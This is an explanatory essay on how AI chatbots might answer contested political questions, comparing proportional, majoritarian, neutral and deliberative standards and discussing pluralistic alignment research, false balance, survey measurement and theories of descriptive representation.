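# How an AI should answer contested questions: in proportion to opinion, with the majority, or neither

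## Four ways to answer a contested question

A contested question is one that informed people disagree on and that evidence alone does not settle. Many political questions are contested, such as whether the law should allow abortion or how many immigrants a country should admit. People now ask chatbots these questions. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. When a chatbot replies, it either gives some views more room than others or treats them all alike, so its answers follow some rule, though the developer may never have written that rule down.

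The four main candidate standards for answering a contested question differ in how they use the opinion distribution, which is the share of a stated population that holds each view.

### One question, four answers

Suppose that a country taxes inheritances, and that a user there asks a chatbot what the government should do about the tax. A reliable survey of the country's adults has found four views:

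| View | What the government should do | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| A | Abolish the tax | 54% |
| B | Keep the tax as it is | 30% |
| C | Raise the tax | 10% |
| D | Stop taxing estates and tax each heir on everything they inherit over a lifetime | 6% |

The country, the survey and the figures are invented. In the figures, one view has a majority, one has a large minority and two have small followings, which is enough variation for the standards to give different answers.

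Under the proportional standard, each view appears in answers in proportion to its support. A developer can arrange this in two ways. The chatbot can give one view per conversation, so that out of every hundred users, 54 read that the tax should be abolished and six read the case for taxing heirs. Or it can give every user the same answer and divide the space in proportion to support. In a 500-word answer, A then gets 270 words and D gets 30, which is awkward because D is the least familiar proposal and needs the most explaining.

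Under the majoritarian standard, the AI gives the view with the most support. Every user reads that the government should abolish the tax, and the answer doesn't mention the view of the 46 percent of adults who disagree. The answer would be the same if A's share were 94 percent, or 40 percent with the rest split among less popular views.

The neutral standard favours no side, however much support each has. The answer sets out the case for each position and recommends none. But somebody has to decide what the sides are, and that decision affects how much room each position gets. With four sides, D gets as much room as A, even though it has a ninth of A's support. If the two sides are abolition and some form of inheritance tax, the supporters of B, C and D share half the answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead defines the best answer as the one that opposing sides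 approve of equally and as highly as possible. Part of the neutral standard is already policy at the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, allows Claude to discuss the arguments about a topic like abortion but asks it, by default, to keep any opinion of its own to itself.

An answer on the deliberative standard reflects what people would think after learning about the question and discussing it, which the survey doesn't measure. Many supporters of A may believe that the tax falls on most families, and might change their minds if they learned that it falls on few. Or they may object to taxing a bequest at all, regardless of who pays. To find out, someone has to convene a minipublic (a group of citizens chosen at random, or nearly so, to study and discuss a public question) or estimate what one would conclude.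 Even a perfect estimate would only give new shares for A, B, C and D, and the developer would still have to decide whether to give the leading view or divide the answer among all four.

### Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have their own terms for this problem. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, or able to represent diverse values and perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep the same three in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. These three kinds of pluralism describe what a model does, while the four standards are claims about what it ought to do by default, and the two lists match only loosely.

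Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model outputs all of them, possibly merged into a single response. Such a model would surely include A and B in its answer about the inheritance tax. The definition leaves the threshold for a significant swath to whoever applies it, so it is less clear whether 6 percent would qualify.

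This kind of pluralism only partly serves the neutral standard. It determines which views an answer includes but not how much space or sympathy each receives, so a long case for A followed by one sentence each on B, C and D could pass. A badly drawn window can also lead to false balance, where a poorly supported view is presented as the equal of a well supported one. To address this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, which moves the answer somewhat towards the proportional standard.

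Distributional pluralism is the proportional standard in its one-view-per-conversation form. A model has it if it gives each answer as often as the reference population would, the reference population being the people whose views the answers are meant to reflect. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the reference population, while M stands for the model and H for the humans. For the invented question the right-hand side is 0.54, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.06. A good match can still conceal large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the case of two groups of equal size, one of which supports an option by 80 percent and the other by 20. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50 percent exactly right. There is a moral difficulty as well, which Sorensen and colleagues concede: a common opinion comes out often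 even when it is harmful, unless the developer first limits the answers to reasonable ones.

With steerable pluralism, a user or developer names a perspective (a school of thought, a culture, a particular value) and the chatbot answers faithfully from it. A student preparing for a debate might ask for only the strongest case for C. None of the four standards corresponds to this, because a standard sets the chatbot's default for when nobody has named a perspective. Steerability is better understood as a way to override that default, whichever one the developer picks.

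None of the three kinds matches the majoritarian standard, perhaps because the vocabulary was built for pluralism. The closest thing in *Position* is a scoring method in which a jury of people, or models of those people, rates each response and a welfare function combines the ratings into one number. The function can take a plain average, count only the least satisfied juror, or follow the majority, though Sorensen and colleagues warn of the "tyranny of the majority" in the last case. The deliberative standard is missing too, but a developer could approximate it without changing the formula by letting g stand for the members of a minipublic after their discussions.

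One model cannot always satisfy every definition at once. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. In the invented question, for example, an answer that contains all four views is not an answer that 54 percent of adults would give.

### What it can mean to mirror opinion

The idea that an AI should mirror the public covers at least three proposals, and people who agree with the general idea may disagree about all of them.

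A chatbot can report what people think, for example that a survey found 54 percent for abolishing the tax, 30 percent for keeping it as it is, and so on. This is a factual statement about the country's adults that anybody can check against the survey, and a neutral answer can include it.

A chatbot can also give one view per conversation, choosing each view as often as people in the population hold it. Its answers then match the spread of opinion only in aggregate. About one user in seventeen gets D, with no means of knowing that few people hold it. If users are a fair cross-section of the adults, this method also makes them less likely to get the view they already hold than if everybody gets A. The chance is 0.54² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.06², or about 40 percent, compared with 54 percent.

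A chatbot can instead include every view in one answer, so that each user sees the whole range. If it gives each view space in proportion to its support, users also see roughly how common each view is.

Some models can write out a population's percentages accurately but do not reproduce them when they generate answers one at a time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) named this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured it in three openly available models using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They asked each model for a group's percentages, and also recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answer options when it had to choose one as a typical member of the group. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37 percent of the questions. The choice probabilities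 were also far more concentrated than the human answers. Entropy, which is higher the more evenly answers are spread, averaged 0.77 for the human respondents and 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages, but only 0.17 to 0.51 for the choice probabilities.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most general-purpose models, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to be better at sampling than at stating percentages. A developer who wants a chatbot to sample its answers would therefore be unwise to assume it can because it states percentages accurately.

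### How a model comes to favour some answers

A language model acquires its leanings in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This rewards the model for producing each continuation about as often as the text does, so a pretrained model's answers are roughly proportional to what people have written, rather than to what a country's adults think. Developers next train it on examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. In the last stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model is trained to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues,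 2026) describes variants that don't use a second model, and others in which an AI system judges the answers using a written list of principles. The usual score doesn't account for how common a view is in the population, so if the judges lean even slightly towards one kind of answer on the inheritance tax, the model can learn to give that kind nearly every time.

Measurements mostly support this. Sorensen and colleagues put survey questions to several models before and after this later training and measured how far their answers were from Americans' answers, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 2. It barely changed for OpenAI's GPT-3 (0.40 to 0.42), and GPT-3's answers to a personality questionnaire came closer to people's after training. These models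 are old and the comparison was small. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) later also reported that, in all ten comparisons, the instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen gave probabilities that matched actual outcomes less well than those of the pretrained versions.

How a model answers contested questions depends a good deal on who trained it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six models on 107 issues before the Swedish election of 2026. GPT was usually close to the neutral standard. It gave mostly one kind of response on 84 issues, and on 77 of them that kind was neutral or ambivalent. Grok often took a side, with mostly outright support for the proposition on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did the same on 38. These counts do not place any model on the left or the right, because support means agreement with the proposition as worded, and the propositions favored different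 political directions.

### One model and many users

An AI model needs a standard for answering contested questions because it answers everyone who asks, and any bias in its answers can affect all of those conversations. A newspaper columnist who wants the inheritance tax abolished can just say so, since readers know whose column it is and can read another. A voter has even less need of a standard, because voters' individual opinions together make up the distribution of public opinion.

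Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and looking for the response that is best across all of them. Its example concerns dangerous household chemicals, but the reasoning applies at least as well to politics. Elsewhere, the constitution warns that a model which nudges people towards its own views could have an "outsized effect on society".

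Competition among chatbots could restore the variety that newspaper readers enjoy, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study set in Switzerland, found that models from five countries converged on the same position when the questions were abstract. Some models' answers also varied with the national language of the question, in ways that did not match the real political divide between Switzerland's language regions.

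Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in an ordinary week, about 5.75 percent of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of about 10 percent on Election Day. Hardly anyone asked outright whom or what to vote for (about 0.01 percent of conversations in the ordinary week). People were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters have presumably heard the fewest other opinions.

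## Deciding whether a question is contested, and among whom

The four standards apply only to contested questions. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should answer that they don't, however many people believe otherwise. So before a developer can apply any of the standards, somebody has to decide which questions are contested. The developer must then choose a reference population for the contested ones, since a figure like 54 percent means little unless we know which group it describes.

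A chatbot does harm when it misjudges whether a question is contested. It lends support to an error if it treats a settled question as contested, and it presents one side's values as knowledge if it treats a contested question as settled.

### Tests from the classroom

Teachers had to decide which questions are contested long before chatbot developers did, and philosophers of education have argued for decades about how to do it. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a particular answer is right, from non-directive teaching, which doesn't. The usual view is that teachers should handle controversial issues non-directively, so they need a test for which issues are controversial.

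Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, trace the debate to the philosopher Robert Dearden, who in 1981 rejected a behavioural criterion under which a question is controversial whenever "numbers of people" disagree about it. Dearden objected that children disagree about the capitals of countries, which they could look up in an atlas. He also feared that the criterion would encourage the idea that truth is whatever some group believes. In 2008, Michael Hand added that the criterion can also miss open questions that are so remote from people's concerns that hardly anybody argues about them.

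Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Hand defends this criterion too. He takes the aim of education to be making students able and inclined to think rationally. A teacher who shares that aim presents the evidence for a claim and encourages students to accept it only if the evidence is good enough. In a later article, *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018), Hand argues that a teacher who tries to persuade students of one side in a reasonable disagreement has to use pressure or manipulation, because the evidence and arguments allow more than one plausible interpretation and so cannot prove that side right. Beliefs acquired this way are hard to correct, since they never rested on evidence. The argument carries over fairly well to a chatbot, whose users may also accept an answer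 because of its confident tone.

A third test, the political criterion, applies to moral questions. It counts a question as controversial if the public values of a liberal democratic state, such as its commitment to basic rights, don't entail an answer. Hand thinks the test confuses teaching with coercion. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's articles, gives the example that the state shouldn't force people to eat well, but a school can sensibly encourage them to. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. They argue that Americans' public morality went from condemning divorce to disputing it to accepting it, and that the political criterion would have reclassified the question each time.

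Anders and Shudak propose calling an issue controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. They also require that the issue matter in students' lives, which a chatbot can assume once somebody has asked about it.

The main difficulty with the epistemic criterion is that somebody has to judge which views are reasonable. In 2007 Hand applied it to the question of whether homosexual acts are wrong. He examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many people disagree with him, including some philosophers. The criterion can therefore treat a question as settled when a survey would show wide disagreement, and the result is only as good as the judge's reasoning. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a partly sympathetic reply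 to Hand, warns that teachers will sometimes mistake controversial moral standards for uncontroversial ones, a mistake developers can also make.

Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, considers both of Hand's main arguments defective but defends a narrower version of the criterion. It covers what he calls momentous propositions, where believing the wrong thing has serious consequences. Whether a vaccine is safe would surely qualify. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections of the intervening years and defends the criterion against one he calls the "value worry".

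### Three questions under five tests

Another test uses Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between correct and reasonable answers. A question is settled if it has a correct answer and contested if it has several reasonable ones. Either kind of answer can qualify through evidence or through the number of people who agree with it, but a correct answer needs much more of one or the other.

The table applies all five tests to three questions.

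| Test | Is the climate warming through human action? | Should the government tax carbon? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Political | Doesn't apply, since the question isn't moral | Contested | Depends on which values are public |
| Epistemic | Settled | Contested | Contested |
| Expert disagreement | Settled | Depends on which experts | Contested |
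| Correct or reasonable | Settled, if verification comes first | Contested | Contested |

The behavioural criterion wrongly classes the cause of global warming as contested. Many people doubt that humans are responsible, but the evidence that they are is overwhelming. The definitions of Sorensen and colleagues can also go wrong here if a developer reads them literally. Under them, human-caused warming is a correct answer because scientists have verified it, but denying it could still qualify as reasonable in any country where enough people do so. A developer can avoid both errors by first checking whether the evidence settles the question, and counting supporters only if it doesn't.

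The carbon tax is harder because it mixes facts and values. In a 2017 interview with Kappan magazine, the education researcher Diana Hess said teachers should separate empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions, and settled questions from open ones. She classed the human causes of warming as a settled empirical question and what to do about warming as an open policy question. But policy questions usually include empirical ones. How far a carbon tax would cut emissions and which households would pay most are empirical questions, while how much people alive today should give up for people in the future is a question of values.

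This is also why the expert test gives no clear result. Many economists regard a carbon tax as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but they have no special authority on what people today owe future generations, or on whether poorer drivers should have to pay more for fuel. An AI that separates these questions can state the tax's likely effects with some confidence and still treat the choice as contested.

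Abortion is the hardest case for the political criterion. People who regard control over one's own body as a basic liberty will conclude that public values require abortion to be legal, and people who think a fetus has a right to life will conclude the opposite. Consulting a constitution doesn't settle the matter. In 2016, when the US Constitution protected abortion, Anders and Shudak still counted the issue as controversial because people had reasoned their way to both positions. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution confers no right to abortion, but the ruling didn't change the moral arguments on either side.

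Some questions of value are not contested. Evidence alone cannot show that slavery is wrong, but hardly any informed person now defends it. Hand argues that a few basic moral standards, including prohibitions on killing, stealing and cheating, have a sound justification because people cannot live together peacefully without them. So a question is contested only if evidence cannot settle it and informed people disagree about it. The question about warming fails the first condition, slavery fails the second, and the carbon tax and abortion meet both.

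The word "informed" is easy to abuse, because developers may be tempted to count anyone who reaches the wrong conclusion as uninformed. It would be safer to define informed people by their knowledge of the relevant facts, which a short quiz can measure, and then see what they conclude.

### False balance and the opposite error

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from newspapers. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. The Boykoffs took every sixth news article from a list of 3,543 and coded how each treated the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Of the 340 articles that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 percent gave the two views roughly equal attention.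 Another 35 percent presented both but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6 percent emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and a further 6 percent presented only the human contribution.

In 1988 and 1989 the coverage did not differ significantly from the scientific consensus, but balance made it do so in every year from 1990 to 2002. The Boykoffs attribute the change to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became prominent in the news. They also cite earlier research suggesting that journalists lack the time and expertise to check claims, so they use balance as a substitute. AI developers have less excuse for this, because a model trained on the scientific literature can usually report which view the evidence supports.

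The BBC ran into the same problem with Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister and prominent climate sceptic. After a 2017 radio interview, listeners complained that the BBC hadn't properly challenged his statements. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the BBC accepted it had fallen short of its own editorial standards. It had already dealt with a complaint about a 2014 interview in which Lawson appeared opposite a climate scientist.

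In 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a short guide to reporting on climate change, which Carbon Brief published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The guide accepts the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as the best science available. It warns against false balance, telling journalists that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". It lets them report that climate change makes a kind of event more frequent and more severe, but cautions them against asserting that it caused a particular flood. A chatbot also needs to judge each claim separately, because a single topic can contain both settled and unsettled claims.

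The Boykoffs' study also makes the opposite error, treating a dispute over values as if experts had settled it. Besides coverage of the causes of warming, the Boykoffs coded 367 articles on what to do about it. Of these, 78 percent gave balanced coverage to courses of action ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The Boykoffs called this bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. Scientists had established that the planet was warming and why. But whether governments should respond with mandatory limits also depends on how people weigh costs, risks and freedoms, so a newspaper has good reason to report several views on that question.

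Maxwell Boykoff later drew this distinction himself. In a Republican presidential debate in December 2007, the moderator asked how many candidates believed that climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". Boykoff objected in 2008 that this combined two questions. Scientists clearly agreed about the human cause, but the seriousness of the threat was a judgement call. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) pointed out that the 2004 study had made the same mistake. Only the 53 percent figure is still good evidence of false balance, although some of the articles counted in the 78 percent may have treated factual claims, such as how well voluntary measures work, as more open than they were.

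### Choosing the reference population

Answering a contested question in proportion to opinion, or with the majority, requires choosing whose opinions to count. That choice can change which view has a majority. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population's distribution of opinion a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open.

Consider two invented countries, North and South, whose people disagree about a carbon tax.

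| | Adults | Chatbot users | Support for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 million | 10 million | 30% |
| South | 20 million | 15 million | 70% |

An overall figure is a weighted average of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) P_H(y | x, g),

where w_g(x) is the share of the population that belongs to group g. If every adult counts equally, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and support for the tax is 38 percent. If each country counts equally, support is 50 percent. If only users count, and they think like their compatriots, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and support rises to 54 percent. A majoritarian chatbot would therefore oppose the tax on behalf of all adults and favour it on behalf of its users.

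A company might prefer its chatbot to reflect its users' opinions because they are the people it serves. But users are not a representative sample of any wider population, and their average views will shift whenever the product becomes popular somewhere new. The choice is also partly circular, since a chatbot can influence the opinions it is supposed to reflect.

A nation is the more natural choice for questions about its own laws, such as the inheritance tax. Researchers favour it too. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field, ten of the eighteen entries for distributional pluralism compare a model with countries or regions, five with subgroups, and three with an undivided population. But the chatbot may not know which country a user is in, and language is a poor guide, since a user writing in Spanish could be in Chicago. A nation can also be too large a unit. American states now set most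 of their own abortion law, so a user in Texas and a user in Massachusetts might reasonably want different figures.

For global problems such as climate change, the relevant population may be the whole world. The most populous countries then dominate the result, and many of the opinions needed have never been measured.

Experts are the right reference for the factual parts of a question. If economists disagree about how much a carbon tax would cut emissions, their disagreement gives users a fair idea of how uncertain the answer is. On the parts that depend on values, experts can contribute arguments, but there is no special reason to count their votes more than other people's.

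### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

A developer can also use published sources instead of a population of people, as Wikipedia does. Its neutrality policy requires an article to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, which editors call due weight. Under the policy, a view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors explicitly doesn't count. Editors can leave views held by a tiny minority out of general articles, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article.

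Due weight is thus a proportional standard, but it measures support in the published literature rather than among the public. It largely prevents false balance on global warming, because few scientific papers deny human causes, however many people do in opinion polls. It can also give an unfamiliar idea more space than its public support would. In the invented survey on inheritance, only 6 percent of adults wanted to replace the estate tax with a tax on each heir's lifetime inheritances. If tax scholars wrote about that proposal often, due weight would give it far more than 6 percent of the answer.

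The rule is easier to criticise on questions of value. People who write for newspapers, journals and academic presses are better educated than the public and differ from it in other ways. A view that millions hold for religious reasons may get less space than its following would suggest if few of the sources that editors trust defend it. Editors also argue at length about which sources are reliable, and because the policy has no formula for prominence, they have to use their judgement to set the proportions.

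A pretrained language model also reflects published text, but without an equivalent of Wikipedia's filter for reliable sources. An argument that appears on a thousand websites can influence the model more than one that appears in a single careful book, unless the developer removes the copies. A developer who wants the model to give each view due weight therefore has to choose which sources to train it on.

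### What surveys measure

If the reference population is people, the developer needs surveys, and survey results depend on how the pollster asks. For decades, the US General Social Survey has asked some respondents whether the government spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Far more people say it spends too little on assistance to the poor, although the two phrases describe much the same thing. The number of sides also depends partly on the questionnaire. If a pollster offers only "legal" and "illegal" as answers on abortion, respondents will fall into two camps, but if the pollster asks about particular stages and circumstances, many will fall in between.

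Some survey respondents have no settled view. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third offered an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many Americans changed their answers to the same question from one interview to the next, seemingly almost at random. The 54 percent who would abolish the inheritance tax could therefore include many people who first thought about it when the interviewer called. A developer can reduce this problem by using surveys that offer "don't know" as an answer, and by keeping that group in the distribution instead of dividing it among the other views.

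Most surveys also ignore how strongly people hold their views. They count a person who mildly prefers abolishing the tax the same as one who lost the family farm to it. Pollsters can ask how much an issue matters to each respondent, but whether a chatbot should give strong feelings more weight is itself contested. Elections don't directly give them more weight, since a reluctant vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one.

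Then there is sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error on a share p is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 6 percent of 1,000 respondents hold a view, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points, so the view's true support is probably between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. That is precise enough for most answers. But a developer who wants the opinions of young rural women may have only 50 respondents, and for a view that half of them hold, the margin is 14 points. Wu and Bodhwani point out that finer groups describe people better only if each group has enough respondents. The margin of error also leaves out errors that a larger sample can't fix, such as those that arise when some kinds of people are more likely to refuse to take part.

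Outside rich countries, there is often no good survey. Even GlobalOpinionQA, a large collection of international survey results for testing language models, has many gaps. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. It has results for only 28,763 of the roughly 273,500 possible pairs of question and country, about a tenth, and the average question covers 14 countries. People who fear their government may also not answer political questions sincerely.

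### How well models estimate opinion

A model that could estimate the missing opinions would be useful to a developer. Researchers first tried to measure how closely models match public opinion in 2023, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford built OpinionQA from surveys of Americans. According to *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary of their study, they gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it, in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups.

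The score is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Dividing this distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score on which 1 is a perfect match. If half the public answers "strongly agree" and half "agree" on a four-point scale, and a model always answers "strongly agree", half of the model's answers would have to move one step out of a possible three. The model therefore scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, which is quite high for a model that misses the view of half the public.

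OpenAI's davinci scored 0.791 for similarity to the general population's opinions. The average demographic group scored 0.949, and even the group furthest from the general population scored 0.865. text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model with preference training, scored only about 0.7. Asking it to answer as a member of a particular party helped only a little, raising its match with Democrats from 0.718 to 0.767 and with Republicans from 0.679 to 0.748.

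Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic soon extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. They found that by default their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as people in a given country would, its answers moved closer to that country's, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

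The *Demographic Pluralism* study is more recent but used small models. Wu and colleagues gave four openly available models the GlobalOpinionQA questions and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between estimated and actual opinion, where zero is a perfect match. When the prompt only named the country, the average distance ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across the models. For a question with two answers, a distance of 0.38 is at least as bad as estimating a 90–10 split when the public is evenly divided. Prompting the models to consider several viewpoints first increased the distance for three of them and hardly changed it for the fourth.

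For each question, the researchers' own method divides a country into groups by age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant. A model writes several perspectives for each group and estimates an answer distribution from each perspective, and the method averages these estimates. This reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29. For a question with two answers, that is still at least as large an error as estimating an 80–20 split when opinion is evenly divided.

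The method worked slightly better when all groups counted equally than when they were weighted by their estimated share of the population. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' larger errors on the larger groups. The result is awkward for anyone who wants a proportional standard, because equal weights don't describe a real population. They seem to help by offsetting the models' errors, and might stop helping with a better model.

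These figures probably understate what a developer could achieve now. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the four in the study, which have about 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The study's estimates also came from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which Liu, Kaneko and Chu found to be much more concentrated than the percentages the same models write out when asked. However, many of the survey results are public and may be in a newer model's training data, so a good score on old questions wouldn't show that the model can estimate opinion on a new one.

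Errors as large as those Wu and colleagues measured can reverse a majority or erase a view held by 6 percent. Until a developer has checked a model's estimates against fresh surveys of the chosen population, it is safer to use the estimates only to list likely views, and to take the percentages from a real poll. If no such poll exists, the chatbot can say that nobody has measured opinion on the question.

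## Why an answer might mirror the public: descriptive representation

Even with a good poll of public opinion, a developer needs a reason to make a chatbot's answers resemble it. Political theorists have debated a similar question for more than two centuries, whether a legislature should resemble the people it makes laws for. The idea that it should is called descriptive representation. Some of the theorists' arguments were made for legislatures and fail when applied to an AI that answers questions.

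### A portrait in miniature

John Adams, the future president, gave a famous early statement of the idea in 1776, when the American colonies were planning new governments. In *Thoughts on Government*, he wrote that a representative assembly should be "in miniature, an exact portrait of the people at large", and should think, feel, reason and act as they do. He wanted equal interests among the people to have equal weight in the assembly, so that it would have an interest in being just.

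Adams also wanted representatives to be better than the people they represented. In the longer extract that the National Constitution Center publishes, he advises a large society to give power to "a few of the most wise and good". It is hard to see how an assembly of such people could also be an exact portrait of the public.

The portrait that Adams described copies people, including how they reason, while a chatbot that matches a poll copies only their conclusions. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, avoids the term "mirror representation" because many people expect every representative, whatever their background, to mirror constituents' views. She uses "descriptive representatives" for people whose own lives are typical of the group they represent. A legislator who has worked on a farm is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers.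 A language model has never worked on a farm, so it cannot represent farmers in this sense, even if its answers resemble what they think.

### Standing for people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin raised objections to descriptive representation that many later theorists took as decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, her basic definition of "to represent" is to "make present again". A map does this by resembling the mountain it stands for, while an attorney does it by acting for a client, whom the attorney need not resemble. Descriptive representatives stand for people, and Pitkin thought that political representation also requires acting for them.

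Pitkin's main objection is that resemblance gives representatives no guidance on what to do. She wrote that the descriptive view has "no room" for "leadership, initiative or creative action". A legislator may be perfectly typical of the district without knowing how to write a budget.

How far this objection applies to a chatbot depends on the request. If a user asks what the country thinks about the inheritance tax, the answer should be judged by how closely it resembles public opinion. If the user asks what the government should do, the chatbot is supposed to help that user think, and knowing that 54 percent want to abolish the tax doesn't show which answer would help most. Pitkin accepted that resemblance is useful when an assembly's task is to talk rather than to govern. Mansbridge considers the choice between talking and governing a false dichotomy, but if Pitkin was right, resemblance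 suits a chatbot that only discusses politics better than it suits a legislature.

Another objection is that somebody has to choose which features of the public to copy. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor mocked a law that required American health advisory boards to be broadly representative of their areas, asking whether left-handers and redheads should have seats too. A chatbot partly avoids this problem because it only has to copy opinions on the user's question. But the developer still has to choose a reference population and how finely to divide the views.

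Pitkin also objected that descriptive representation provides no accountability, because people can answer for what they have done, but it makes little sense to ask them to answer for being typical. We can blame a developer whose chatbot misstates public opinion, just as we blame the painter for a portrait that is a poor likeness. But the developer is then responsible only for accuracy, and voters can demand much more than that of a politician.

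### How much room each view needs

Mansbridge answers the left-handers objection by distinguishing deliberation, in which members of a democratic assembly work out which policies are good and where interests conflict, from aggregation, in which they settle a conflict by voting. Left-handers should have a voice in deliberation when their perspective is relevant, such as in the design of surgical instruments, and weight in a vote when their interests conflict with other people's.

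In principle, only aggregation requires proportionality. A vote is fair if each interest has strength in proportion to its numbers, for the same reason that each citizen gets one vote in a referendum. Deliberation in theory needs only one member per perspective, because a good argument counts the same however many people make it. Mansbridge adds that an assembly shouldn't reproduce every view, and that its selection process should work to some degree against useless or harmful views.

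This distinction weakens the case for the proportional standard, because a chatbot's answer doesn't settle anything by vote. The user reads it and then decides what to think, so the answer resembles a contribution to deliberation, where each relevant view needs enough room to be understood. In the inheritance example, a proportional answer gives 30 words to taxing heirs, which is probably too few.

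Mansbridge gives four reasons why disadvantaged groups may need proportional numbers even in deliberation. Several members often produce better ideas than one. Members may need allies before they dare to state an unpopular position, and numbers to convince others that their group really holds it. The group needs enough members to sit on every committee that settles details. Finally, one member cannot express the disagreements within the group.

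Most of these reasons don't apply to a chatbot. It needs no allies, it can be present in every conversation, and it can show that a view is widely held by citing a poll. Disagreement within groups still matters. Some supporters of abolishing the tax may worry about family farms, while others object to taxing bequests at all, and one sentence could not adequately explain both views. A larger group may well have more varied reasons, which would justify giving it somewhat more space, though hardly nine times as much.

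A chatbot that gives one view per conversation performs both functions less well. In an assembly of a hundred, the six members who favour taxing heirs can address the other 94 and perhaps persuade them. If a chatbot samples its answers in the same proportions, most users never see the case for taxing heirs. John Stuart Mill supported proportional representation partly so that minorities would be heard in Parliament, and sampling answers this way would not achieve that.

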